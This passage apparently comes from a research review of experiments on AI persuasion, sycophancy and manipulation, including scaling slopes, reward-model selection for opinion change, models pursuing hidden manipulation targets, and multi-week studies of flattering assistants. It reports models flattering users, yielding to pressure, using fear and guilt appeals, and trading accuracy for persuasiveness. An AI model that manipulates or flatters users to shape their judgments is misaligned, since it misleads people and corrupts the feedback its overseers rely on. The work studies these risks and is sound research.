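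A message from a model of average size (about 38 billion parameters) moved opinion by 5.8 percentage points. Persuasion rose by 1.26 points (interval 0.65 to 1.87) for each unit of the natural logarithm of the parameter count, or about 2.9 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. The preprint called this a log scaling law, while the journal version, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), called it diminishing returns. Both descriptions fit, because a step from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters adds as much persuasion as a step from 10 billion to 100 billion, though the second step costs far more.

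To find the reason, the team scored the messages for length, readability, and moral and emotional language. They also gave each message a single score for whether it was legible, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Only this last score reliably predicted persuasion. Once they adjusted for it, the effect of size shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant. The largest models already had perfect scores, so the team expected the gains from size to stop soon, at least for static messages. On this reading, the effect of size mostly reflects small models' failure to write coherent messages and has little to do with skill at influence. That was good evidence for the small-and-checked view, although the team had not preregistered this part of the analysis.

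### Conversations

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al.) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Talking with GPT-4o shifted people's views 2.9 points more than reading a 200-word message written by the same model. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.6 points.

Each participant rated their agreement with a policy position on three items from 0 to 100, explained the rating in their own words, talked with a model for 2 to 10 turns, and then gave the ratings again. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. The researchers told the model which side to argue and randomly assigned it one of eight approaches, such as storytelling, appeals to the listener's moral values, or facts and evidence. The effect is the difference between these participants' final ratings and those of a control group that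 had no persuasive conversation, adjusted for initial ratings.

The team estimated the slope using 17 models with no special training in persuasion, from one with half a billion parameters up to Grok-3.

| Models | Points per tenfold compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 | +1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Open models with identical post-training | +1.83 | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Models post-trained by their developers | +0.32 | −1.18 to 1.85 |

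The slope for the open models is the cleanest of the three, and it agrees fairly well with the 2024 result for written messages. If developers increase training data in step with parameters, ten times the compute allows about 3.2 times the parameters, so the 2024 slope becomes roughly 1.45 points per tenfold increase in compute. As in 2024, part of the slope may come from very small models that argue badly. But a straight line fits the data well, which is some evidence that the gain isn't all among the smallest models.

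Among the developers' own models, persuasiveness has little relation to size. The GPT-4o of March 2025 moved people by 11.8 points. GPT-4.5, with perhaps five or six times the compute, moved them by 10.5, and Grok-3, with perhaps twelve times, by 9.1. The interval is too wide for this to be evidence that scale stops mattering at the frontier, but the results do show that a company's larger model is not necessarily more persuasive than its smaller one.

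### Scale against post-training

An older version of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and of the same estimated scale, moved people by only 8.6 points. The gap between the two versions was 3.5 points in a direct comparison. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute, a model would need about 160 times the compute to close that gap. So the largest difference the team found between two frontier models of equal size came from post-training, though we can't tell from this comparison whether training on users' approval contributed to it.

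The researchers also altered the post-training themselves. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each one had moved a person's opinion. At each turn the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted movement. Selecting replies this way added 2.32 points to a baseline of 7.3 for two open Llama models, with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. Training the models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations added only 0.26 points, which was not significant. For the developers' models, selection by the reward model added 0.63 points on average to a baseline of 9.8.

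Here people's reactions did affect what a system said next, and selecting on those reactions produced more influence. That supports the first premise of the amplification thesis, though the reaction was a change of opinion and the researchers had asked for persuasion. There is less support for the second premise, that capability amplifies the effect of selection. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter model rose from about 6 points to about 9. The two Llama models gained 2.32 points on average, so the larger one, with 50 times the compute, probably gained less than the smaller one. The developers' models gained even less, which is the opposite of what the premise implies. But the figures for the small model are rounded, and the team suggests that the developers' models may have gained less because their drafts resemble one another, which leaves less to choose from.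 Reinforcement learning might not have the same limit, because it changes the model itself.

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern with 835 people and static texts written by one 8-billion-parameter model. Training on persuasive arguments made the texts 0.30 standard deviations more persuasive than those from the previous stage. A further stage, which trained the model to prefer stronger arguments over weaker ones, added only 0.03. But with about 167 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of around 0.3 or more, so it could easily have missed a modest gain from the last stage. It also found no difference between GPT-4's texts and a neutral text, which is hard to reconcile with the much larger 2024 experiment. The 2025 result for the reward model seems more reliable.

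Accuracy usually fell where persuasion rose. Automated fact-checking, which the team validated against two professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all the models' claims as accurate. The share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o than for the August version. Using the reward model lowered the Llama models' share by 2.2 points. Telling GPT-4o to argue from information made it more persuasive but cut its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. Each additional factual claim was associated with a rise in persuasion of about 0.3 points, and models that made more claims tended to get more of them wrong. False claims don't appear to be especially persuasive. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to fabricate information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 points, but it did not become more persuasive. Among the open models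 with identical tuning, larger ones were more accurate, so scale alone doesn't explain the loss of accuracy.

### Against debaters and canvassers

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with skilled human persuaders. Between October 2025 and May 2026, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a model. The control group chatted with GPT-4o about something non-political.

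The models moved opinion by about 13 points, compared with 4.7 for members of the public, 6.9 for professional canvassers, and 8.3 for elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had picked the issues themselves and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Some of them then trained with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. After this training, they moved opinion by 9.7 points, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

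Speed and length explain much of the gap. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the models to human speed and length, their effect fell by 4.2 points and matched that of the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0, interval −1.7 to 1.6). Checkable claims per conversation dropped from about 37 to 12. Assistants have no such limits, so the unrestricted figure is the relevant one for evaluators. The effect may have a ceiling, though, because writing more adds little when a model already writes faster than people can read.

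Participants also rated their conversation partners, which is the closest these experiments come to grading. The limit on speed and length lowered ratings for strength of argument and for how much people felt they had learned by about 12 points each. People could hardly tell when a partner's claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with the sense that the partner had lied, and false claims were as strongly associated as true ones with feeling that one had learned a lot. If Dana graded replies this way, she would reward volume whether or not the content was true. Training could exploit this weakness, but she already has it, so it is not yet evaluator shaping.

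The effect extended to behaviour in a separate experiment, where people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 increased donations by 21 pence over the control group, and canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased them by 7 pence.

### How much of the effect lasts

In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained one month after the conversations. The revised version of the 2026 paper by Hackenburg and colleagues, now titled *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, reports a follow-up in September 2026, a median of 10 months after the conversations about policy. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), or about 14% of its original size, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4.

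If 40% of an effect survived each month, only 0.01% would remain after ten months. The effect therefore seems to fade quickly at first and then slowly, though the two follow-ups involved different models and issues. Neither team tested whether the small remaining effects add up over repeated conversations.

The follow-ups also can't show whether more capable models have longer-lasting effects, because the first covered only GPT-4o and the second combined all the models into one figure. If persistence rose with capability, the slope for immediate effects would understate how quickly lasting influence grows with capability.

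### Tests of newer models

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) independently repeated part of this work with later models in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. They tested seven models from four companies on 19,145 participants in two rounds, in August and November 2025, and measured changes in the share of people who supported the side the model argued for. All the models were more persuasive than campaign advertisements. In both rounds, Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok 4 was the least.

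Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability have substantially increased persuasiveness, but they did not estimate a slope. Their data allow only a rough check, using Grok 4 as the reference because it was in both rounds. On the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 4 led Grok 4 by 3.2 points in August, and its successor led by 6.0 in November. OpenAI's model went from 1.0 behind to 3.8 ahead, and Google's lead grew from 1.4 to 2.9. These gains suggest a positive slope among developers' models. However, each change has a standard error of roughly 2.5 points, and in the second round the models always argued against the participant's existing view.

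Chen and colleagues also failed to replicate one of the main findings of 2025. Hackenburg and colleagues had found that telling models to use facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive than a basic instruction did. Chen and colleagues used the same wording in their first round, but found no overall advantage in either round. In November, the instruction helped Claude and Grok a little but cut GPT-5's effect from 20 points to 11. Making many claims is therefore not the most persuasive strategy for every model, and a limit on how many claims a model can make would not necessarily limit how persuasive it can be.

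### From a slope to points per year

If developers quadruple training compute every year, it grows by about 0.6 of a tenfold step annually on a log scale. The slope for all 17 models, 1.59 points per tenfold increase, then gives about 1 point a year (interval 0.6 to 1.3). The slope for the open models gives 1.1 points a year, and the slope for the developers' models gives 0.2 (interval −0.7 to 1.1).

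Better algorithms might speed this up. If they also double effective compute every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, total effective compute grows about elevenfold a year and the main figure rises to 1.7 points. This calculation goes beyond the evidence, since the persuasion team did not adjust its measure of compute for better algorithms.

Hackenburg and colleagues put the persuasiveness of a frontier model in 2025 at 10.6 points. At 1 point a year, scale alone would raise this to about 15.5 in five years. But they estimate that the best combination of model, instructions, personalisation and post-training in their data already reached 15.9, so a determined persuader could have had that level of persuasiveness in 2025. Post-training can raise persuasiveness much faster than scale. The 3.5-point difference between the two versions of GPT-4o arose in less than eight months. One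 pair of models can't establish a trend, but a forecast based only on compute could badly underestimate how fast persuasiveness grows.

### What the slope implies for evaluators

For the amplification thesis, the most useful result is that the slope is small relative to the starting level. Ten times the compute adds 1.59 points to a base of 10.6, which raises total shaping, in the earlier accounting, by only 15% through efficacy. At that slope, compute would have to grow by a factor of several million for efficacy alone to double the total. An assistant that flattered twice as often would also double it. So if shaping is growing fast, most of the growth probably comes from propensity and hours of use, which such experiments hold fixed.

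These numbers could also overstate or understate the effect on evaluators. The participants knew that the subject was political and may have been on their guard, whereas Dana is not when she asks her assistant for help. But an assistant that gives advice without being told to persuade will usually push less hard. Opinions about the minimum wage may also be easier or harder to change than a sense of what makes a good reply, and the experiments provide no way to estimate one effect from the other.

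The researchers also did not feed participants' new opinions back into training, apart from the conversations that the 2025 team used for persuasion training. Even there, the team rewarded movement towards a side it had chosen, and did not check whether participants increasingly preferred the model's kind of answer.

### A version that would test evaluator shaping

Researchers could reuse most of the 2025 design. They would keep the small and the large Llama model with their identical tuning, drop the instruction to persuade, and let people ask for everyday advice. The reward model would predict whether a reply gets a thumbs up instead of whether it changes an opinion. A random half of each model's users would receive whichever of 12 drafts had the highest predicted approval, and the other half would receive one of the 12 at random. The two halves would differ only in selection for approval,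 so they would be more closely matched than the groups in any comparison of companies' products. Everyone, including a control group without an assistant, would grade anchor pairs before the conversations, after them and a month later.

In the last step, the team would train one new reward model on ratings from people who had used the approval-selected version and another on ratings from the control group. Both would then score the same fresh set of replies. If the first reward model gave a larger advantage to replies in the style of the approval-selected system, the change in people would have reached the training signal. Without this step, the experiment would show that the graders had changed, but not that the change would help the next version.

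The larger Llama model has about 50 times the compute of the smaller one, or 1.7 tenfold steps. Suppose that with randomly chosen drafts the small model shifts grades by 1 point and the large one by 2, a slope of 0.6 points per tenfold compute. With drafts selected for approval, three outcomes would be informative:

- Shifts of 2 and 6 points give a slope of about 2.4. Selection for approval would then matter more in the more capable model, which favours the amplification thesis, provided that the shifts lasted and reached the new reward model.
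- Shifts of 2 and 3 points give a slope of 0.6 again. Selection would add a point at either size, but its effect would not grow with capability. This would count against the amplification thesis, though the overall shift would still be rising.
- Shifts of 2 and 2 points give a slope of zero. Selection would add nothing in the larger model, as the smaller gains of the stronger models in 2025 might lead one to expect. This favours the small-and-checked view, and would favour it more if both shifts were too small to change which replies a reward model prefers.

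By the earlier calculation, detecting an extra shift of 2 points from the small model to the large one would take about 12,600 people, fewer than the 27,605 in the second of the three 2025 studies. A null result would still leave some doubt, because choosing among 12 drafts optimises much less strongly than full reinforcement learning, and a single conversation gives little time to change anyone's standards. The team would need to repeat the test with models trained directly on approval and with people who used them for weeks.

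## Comparing successive models under one protocol

A new release of an assistant usually differs from the last in training data, post-training and manner as well as size, and users get all these changes at once. The direct way to find out whether newer assistants shift their evaluators more is to test successive releases in the same experiment with real people. Each existing study covers only part of this.

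### Two models in the same five-minute conversation

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran the same experiment with two models about six months apart. Participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other and told them which, and they chatted by text for five minutes. The AI and the human listeners received the same instructions to be supportive and empathetic. The AI was GPT-4o in September and October 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 in March and April 2026.

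Afterwards, 70.1% of the people who had talked with an AI said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked with a human. The gap of 24.6 points overstates the effect somewhat, because the two groups already differed before they chatted. From the paper's counts, 67.7% of the AI group and 62.2% of the human group had wanted an AI at the start, so

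induced shift = (70.1 − 67.7) − (45.5 − 62.2) = 19.1 points

Most of this comes from the people who talked with a human and then became more willing to do so again. Among those who talked with an AI, the preference for an AI rose by only 2.4 points. Every participant had a conversation, so the experiments can't show how much the AI changed people compared with no conversation. The small rise suggests that it may not be much, though the wording of the question also changed slightly between the two times it was asked.

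These results combine both models, and Shi and colleagues report the tests for each experiment in a supplement. They do give a few details separately. GPT-4o wrote about 47 words per message and Claude about 66. In the first experiment, 69.6% of participants initially preferred an AI, compared with 63.2% in the second.

Separate results would still be a poor way to compare generations, because the researchers used Claude only to check that their findings held for a different model. Any difference between the two models' results could come from the change of company, from six months of news about AI, or from the different people who signed up. Each of the four groups also had only 194 to 266 people, so the two models' effects would have to differ by about 18 points for the difference to show up reliably. The 28-day study in the same paper used only GPT-4o, so it doesn't compare generations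 either.

Dana could become more willing to talk to an AI without changing her idea of a good reply, so the outcome isn't a grading standard. She may spend more hours with the AI, though, and hours are one of the factors in total shaping.

People who had wanted an AI rated its empathy higher than people who had wanted a human did, although an automated judge found no difference in how empathetic the AI's messages were. If users chose their own model in a later comparison, a newer model could therefore get higher ratings just because the people who picked it were keener on it.

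### Sixty models and an insistent user

Parikh's *Conduct Under Pressure* covers many more generations, but its users were scripted, not real people. Parikh wrote nine scenes, each with four user messages that every model received in the same order, regardless of its replies. In one scene, a maths teacher insists that 5 × 9 is 54. In another, a user wants a doctor's note for a sick day they did not take. In a third, a user is quitting work to day-trade and wants encouragement. The models were given no goal, and their only instruction was to reply briefly in plain prose.

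For each scene, Parikh wrote down in advance the position a model should keep. A model "folds" if it gives up that position at any point, including by apologising for a warning. Six language models labelled the transcripts, and their labels agreed closely with his.

More capable models folded less often. The rank correlation of −0.64 reported earlier came from the first three scenes. Parikh later added six more, with predictions registered in advance, and these gave −0.69. The pattern also holds within companies, at −0.58 and −0.83, so it doesn't arise merely because the companies with the most capable models also train models that fold less often.

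This contrasts with a 2022 finding by Ethan Perez and colleagues, whom Parikh cites, that sycophancy grew with scale. Both findings could be right. If developers work to reduce sycophancy between releases, it could increase with size among models trained the same way and still decrease from one release to the next.

Capability and release date rise together too closely for Parikh to separate their effects, so the trend could come from capability or from better training. Either explanation counts against the amplification thesis for this behaviour, because either folding doesn't grow with capability or training has kept up with it. But if the trend comes from training, a developer who stopped training against folding could release a model that was both more capable and more sycophantic.

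The scene most like Dana's conversations fits the trend less well. A nursing student in the last semester plans to drop out and run an Etsy shop, and after two warnings asks the model to "just be happy for me". The models folded in 83% of runs of this scene. All nine OpenAI models released in 2026 folded both times, and seven of them folded on no other scene. Anthropic's models from the 4.5 generation onwards never folded on any scene until Claude Opus 5.5, which folded both times on this one. In the transcript Parikh prints, a GPT-6 model warns the student twice, then says it is happy for them and apologises for having dwelt on the risks.

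Parikh grants that a reasonable person might do the same, and nothing in the reply is false. But newer models could be getting firmer about arithmetic and forged letters while staying just as willing to offer the gentle agreement that users enjoy. One scene with two runs per model is too little evidence to establish this.

Parikh kept the six later scenes because a trial group of eleven models split on them, so the fold rates are also weak evidence of how often models fold in ordinary use. In the scene with the doctor's note, 94% of the folds came in the first reply, before the user had applied any pressure. Those models were complying with a bad request, which may have a different cause from giving in to someone who is upset.

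### Models with a hidden target

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a trend that seems to go in the opposite direction. It tested 13 models on 1,000 scenarios, such as a person close to retirement who can't decide between safe deposits and riskier investments. GPT-4o played the user for four turns. A second copy of GPT-4o then scored the dialogue from 0 to 10 on each of 15 kinds of manipulation, such as flattery and invented facts.

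Four models had average manipulation scores above 30 out of a possible 150: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2. All four were among the five models with the highest Chatbot Arena leaderboard scores. The other, GPT-5.4, had the second-highest leaderboard score but a manipulation score in the lower group.

The researchers told each model that it was a "dialogue-guiding AI", gave it a hidden target and a description of the user's vulnerabilities, and had it write a private plan for reaching the target before every reply. The models were therefore not behaving as they would with an ordinary user. The judge read the plans along with the replies. The researchers told it to count even one extra sympathetic sentence as manipulation if the model had planned it, and not to give a zero lightly. As a result, a model that follows instructions well and plans explicitly will tend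 to score high. The test measures how thoroughly a model pursues a hidden target, but not how often it would manipulate someone if it weren't given one.

The scores are also uncertain. On 1,680 dialogues that people also annotated, the judge's scores correlated with theirs at 0.46, so the two sets of scores shared only about a fifth of their variation. Yue and colleagues report that the simulated user's independence fell as manipulation rose, with a correlation of −0.89. But the same judge produced both scores, and the simulated user had instructions to waver 30% to 60% of the time when the AI targeted a weakness. Chatbot Arena is also a poor measure of capability here, because a model that is good at winning people over could score high on both Chatbot Arena and manipulation.

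GPT-5.4 is still informative because it shows that a highly rated model can score low under the same conditions. In a further test, the researchers told two models to put objectivity and the user's autonomy first. DeepSeek-V3.2's score for encouraging dependence fell by 1.41 points out of 10 under this instruction, and rose by 0.70 when the researchers instead added pressure to reach a particular outcome. GPT-5.4's effect on the simulated user's independence hardly changed in either case.

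Differences between companies also complicate any trend across generations. The newer Gemini and Qwen models are in the high group and the older ones are not, but every GPT model since GPT-3.5 is in the low group, as are both Claude models. The older and newer models in a family are also not always the same kind of product. The older Gemini, for example, is a lighter "Flash" model.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for OpenAI. Ten recent models tried to change another model's opinion. GPT-5.2 produced the smallest average shift, 2.69, and Gemini 3 Pro the largest, 5.21. When the models tried to influence a vote, GPT-5.2 succeeded 65.3% of the time, while an open ByteDance model with only 36 billion parameters succeeded 91.7% of the time. The paper concludes that recent reasoning models persuade much better than earlier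 generations, but its tables for these two tests list only the ten recent models.

### How often a model manipulates and how far people move

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a single model, Gemini 3 Pro, but measured both its behaviour and its effect on real people. Participants first rated their view from 0 to 100 on a public policy, how to split an investment, or which of two food supplements they preferred. They then talked with the model for at least five exchanges or read information cards that favoured one side. Afterwards they rated their view again and chose whether to act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

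In one version of the conversations, the researchers told the model to pursue its covert goal using particular manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the other, they gave it the goal without telling it to use the cues, and told it not to deceive anyone. The team counted the cues in the policy conversations and found them in 30.3% of replies in the first version and 8.8% in the second. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs or actions on policy.

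Some cues may have been counterproductive. People were less likely to move towards the model's side if their conversations included appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to if the conversations included attacks on other groups. These are only correlations, since the researchers did not assign individual cues at random. A model might appeal to fear when a person is already resisting.

If the same pattern holds across model generations, a successor could use a third as many manipulative cues and still influence people just as much. Counting cues would then make the new model look much safer than its effect on people justifies.

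The size of the effects also depended on the subject and the country. The model did best against the cards on investments and worst on health, where the version without instructions to manipulate strengthened people's existing beliefs less often than the cards did. Results in India differed significantly from those in the United States or the United Kingdom in 22 of 24 comparisons. Comparing two models would therefore require testing both on the same mix of subjects and countries.

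Akbulut and colleagues designed their materials for others to reuse. If they reran the study with Gemini 3 Pro and its successor side by side, they would have a direct comparison of the two generations, though only of how much the models influence people when instructed to.

### Why the results differ

The studies gave the models different tasks and judged the results in different ways.

| Study | Model's task | User | Measure | Judge |
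|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Listen with empathy | People | Choice of AI or human next time | Participants |
| Parikh | Reply briefly | Fixed script | Giving up a position | Six language models |
| Yue and colleagues | Reach a hidden target | GPT-4o | Fifteen kinds of manipulation | GPT-4o |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Argue for a hidden side | People | Beliefs, actions and manipulative cues | Participants, and a language model for the cues |

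Differences between the tasks probably explain most of the disagreement between Parikh and Yue et al. More capable models generally follow instructions better, so they pursue a hidden target more thoroughly when they have one. Without a target, they may be better at sticking to a correct answer. Also, the user pushes the model in Parikh's scenes, while the model pushes the user in CogManip, so a stubborn model would do well on Parikh's test and could do badly on CogManip.

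Dana's assistant shapes her by yielding, so Parikh's scenes are closer to her case. His evidence suggests that yielding has become less common from one generation to the next, which gives the small-and-checked view some support. But his users are scripts whose preferences can't change, so the scenes can't measure how much a model shifts a real person's standards. A model that yields half as often might still shift them further if its remaining flattery were more effective.

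The choice of judge could matter too. Parikh repeated his analysis three times, each time leaving out the judges from one company, and the differences between companies remained. Yue and colleagues used only one judge, which gave all three GPT models fairly low manipulation scores. The Claude models also scored low, so this may not be favouritism, but a second judge from another company would have been a useful check.

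### A design that compares generations directly

In a decisive study, only the model would change between waves. Before the first wave, the researchers would fix the anchor pairs, the questions, the hours of use, the screen participants see and the short neutral instruction the model receives. Participants would bring their own everyday problems, as Dana does, and nobody would give the model a target. Participants would grade the anchor pairs before they started, after several weeks of use and again a month later.

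The researchers would connect to each model directly, without the company's app, so that a memory feature added in a later year would not affect the comparison. A separate group could use the full product, because such features may be part of how an assistant shapes people.

Within each wave, researchers would randomly assign each person a model, and the interface would not show which one. This avoids the problem with comparing the two experiments by Shi and colleagues, where everyone in the autumn got one model and everyone in the spring got another. Each wave also needs a control group without an assistant.

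At least one old model should stay in every wave, because people change between waves as well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant shifts its users' grades by 4 points in the first year. A year later its successor shifts them by 5, which looks like a rise of 1 point. But the researchers also test the old assistant again, and it now shifts grades by only 3 points because people have become warier. The rise of 1 point therefore combines two larger changes:

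5 − 4 = (5 − 3) − (4 − 3)

The successor has an effect 2 points larger than the old assistant's when both face the same people, and people have become 1 point more resistant. Comparing these changes tests the premise that evaluators do not keep up with the systems. Keeping two old models from different companies would be better because it would show whether people have merely learned to recognise one assistant's habits. If they have, that assistant's effect will fall while the other's stays the same.

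The study also needs several developers and several releases from each, since one company's choices can look like a general trend. Suppose the change from one release to the next varies between cases with a standard deviation of 2 points. With one step from each of four developers, the average change has a standard error of 1 point, however many people take part. With only four steps, the average must be about 3.2 standard errors from zero to be significant, so a true average rise of 2 points would usually be missed. With three steps from each developer, the standard error falls to about 0.6 or less, and a rise of 2 points would be clear.

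To separate the effects of capability and release date, each wave should include a small recent model about as capable as an older flagship. If the two models shift people equally, capability is the better explanation. If the small recent model shifts them less, developers have probably improved their training.

Each developer would also have to supply, for every model, the matched copy described earlier, which has had no feedback training. Outsiders can make these copies for open models, but only the developer can make them for closed ones. Developers would need to make them around the time of release, while they still have the base model and the training setup.

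Finally, a smaller group in each wave should talk with the same models, this time instructed to persuade participants to prefer flattering replies. This group's results would show how efficacy changes. Changes in propensity can be measured by counting the flattering replies in the ordinary conversations.

### The problem of retired models

The design depends on access to old models, which researchers can lose quickly. Parikh ran his 60 models between June and September 2026, but he could not include six of them when he ran the second set of scenes on 22 September. He also used Llama 3.1 70B in place of Llama 3 70B. That substitution is reasonable in a survey of 60 models, but it would defeat the purpose of keeping an old model in every wave. Even models with the same name can differ greatly, as the two versions of GPT-4o did in the persuasion experiments of 2025. Researchers therefore need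 the exact version of the old model, with the same settings.

Automated judges and simulated users can become unavailable too. If OpenAI withdrew the version of GPT-4o that scored the dialogues in CogManip, nobody could score a later model on quite the same scale.

Because Parikh published his transcripts, other researchers can relabel the old models' replies using new criteria. But they can't ask those models anything new or find out how a person would have responded to them over several weeks.

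If a company gives no lasting access to its models, researchers can compare model A with model B one year, B with C the next, and so on, then add up the differences. The errors also accumulate. If each comparison has a standard error of 1 point, the total after nine comparisons has a standard error of 3 points, which could hide a substantial trend.

Open models are the most dependable to keep for later comparison because anyone who has saved the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can keep running them. But they may differ from the leading commercial assistants, so the study would still need some of those. Developers could keep retired versions running for approved researchers only, or deposit the weights with a public body that runs the experiments itself. Either arrangement would cost money and create a security risk, but the study would need only a few models from each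 company.

### Results that would favour each view

If the amplification thesis is right, successors at most developers should shift grades more than their predecessors do in the same wave. The increase should be larger for the feedback-trained versions than for their matched copies, and people's resistance should grow more slowly than the models' influence. For example, successors might gain 2 points a year while their matched copies gain 0.5 and the old models' effect falls by 0.5.

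If the small-and-checked view is right, the shifts should stay too small to affect training, as judged by a limit the researchers set beforehand. Successive models might not get better at shifting evaluators, or they might gain 1 point a year while people become 1 point more resistant. A shift that rose with one release and fell with the same developer's next release would also support this view, especially if users had complained in between. The time between the rise and the fall would show how quickly correction works.

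If the matched copies' influence on evaluators grew as much as that of the feedback-trained versions, something other than training on approval would be causing the increase, so neither view would be quite right.

Newer models may also flatter less often while their users' standards shift further. Tests like Parikh's would then show steady improvement across generations, even though the larger shift in users' standards would support the amplification thesis.

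## Following assistant users for weeks and months

Dana's standards changed over a spring of evening conversations, and an experiment with one short conversation per person is unlikely to detect such a change. To detect it, researchers have to follow the same people for weeks or months and randomly vary what the assistant does. Four recent studies of this kind each followed about a thousand people or more, one for only five days and the others for three or four weeks. None was designed to compare how successive models affect people, or to measure changes in how people grade fixed answers. But they show which attitudes change with repeated use and how hard it is to keep people in a long study.

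### A month of daily conversations with ChatGPT

In one of the two four-week studies, carried out with OpenAI, researchers asked people to talk to ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. One group got personal prompts, such as reflecting on what they were most grateful for. Another got non-personal prompts, such as how historical events shaped modern technology, and the third chose their own topics. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported the effects on loneliness and dependence. Shi and colleagues later reported how the conversations changed whom people would rather talk to.

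Before and after the 28 days, participants said whether they would choose a chatbot, a human or both to talk to about personal issues. Among the 981 people in the analysis, the share choosing a chatbot rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. These shares hardly changed in the non-personal group.

| Topic | Chose AI, before and after | Chose a human, before and after |
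|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Own choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The study had no group without a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues warn that holidays or the season could explain the changes they saw in loneliness. This is less of a concern for the preferences discussed here, because the season should have affected all the groups alike. Relative to the non-personal group, personal conversations shifted preferences towards AI by 11.6 − (−1.2) = 12.8 points. This difference measures the effect of talking to ChatGPT about one's own life instead of about history or technology, not the effect of having an assistant.

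The groups also differed before they started, when 31.6% of the personal group chose AI, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. With roughly 327 people in each, random assignment would rarely produce a gap that large. It may have come from the exclusions, since the team dropped enrollees who missed daily tasks, sent too few messages or skipped surveys, out of 2,539 in total. If people who disliked discussing their lives with a chatbot gave up on the personal prompts, those who remained would have been unusually open to it. Shi and colleagues adjusted for initial preferences and still found that the odds of choosing AI were three times as high in the personal group, but the people who remained may also have been more open to changing their preferences.

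The team used automated classifiers to look for features of the conversations that predicted the final choice. People whose feelings ChatGPT validated one standard deviation more often had about twice the odds of choosing AI at the end. This fits the idea that agreement wins users over, but the researchers did not vary the amount of validation, and people who bring more problems to a chatbot also tend to get more sympathy from it.

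All of this concerns what people said they would do. As with the five-minute conversations, greater willingness to talk to an AI isn't a grading standard, though it may lead to more hours of use and more ratings.

### Three weeks with a flattering assistant

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic assistant, a neutral one, one that challenged its users, or no AI. All three assistants were the same version of GPT-4o with different instructions. The neutral assistant's responses went through a second pass to remove validating language, because models tend to agree with people even without instructions to do so. Participants with an assistant had 12 conversations with it over three weeks about questionable choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting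 sleep.

Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their assistant and from close friends and family. Ratings were higher for friends and family, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a 7-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral one (d = 0.19). This difference between the groups appeared early and persisted for all three weeks.

Each group rated a different assistant, so the difference between them may not reflect evaluator shaping. People may have liked the flattering assistant better without any change in their tastes. In a separate experiment in the paper, 500 people tried all three styles, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. The difference in the three-week study also appeared early,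 which fits an existing taste better than a slowly changing one.

Satisfaction with real-world social interactions is a better candidate, because everyone was rating the same kind of thing. It averaged 5.51 out of 7 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group, although both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. The sycophantic group felt nearly as understood by the assistant as by the people in their lives, a narrower gap than in the neutral group. In the team's analysis, this narrower gap accounted for about 41% of the difference in satisfaction. If that is right, three weeks of flattery changed the standard by which people judged their friends. It may also have changed their standard for judging AI replies, but nobody tested that.

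The team had registered social satisfaction as an exploratory measure, so the result needs repeating. Flattery also had no detectable effect on how understood people felt by others (d = −0.08). But with about 340 people per group, a simple comparison reliably detects only differences of about 0.2 or larger, so the study could easily have missed an effect as small as 0.08. The group without AI filled in only the first and last surveys, so it can't serve as a baseline for the weekly questions.

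### Five days of relationship advice

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested whether an assistant affects people more when it has information about them. In the study, 992 people discussed relationships with an assistant for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One group's assistant had no record of earlier conversations, another group's received summaries of them, and a third group's received a profile of the user based on a long survey.

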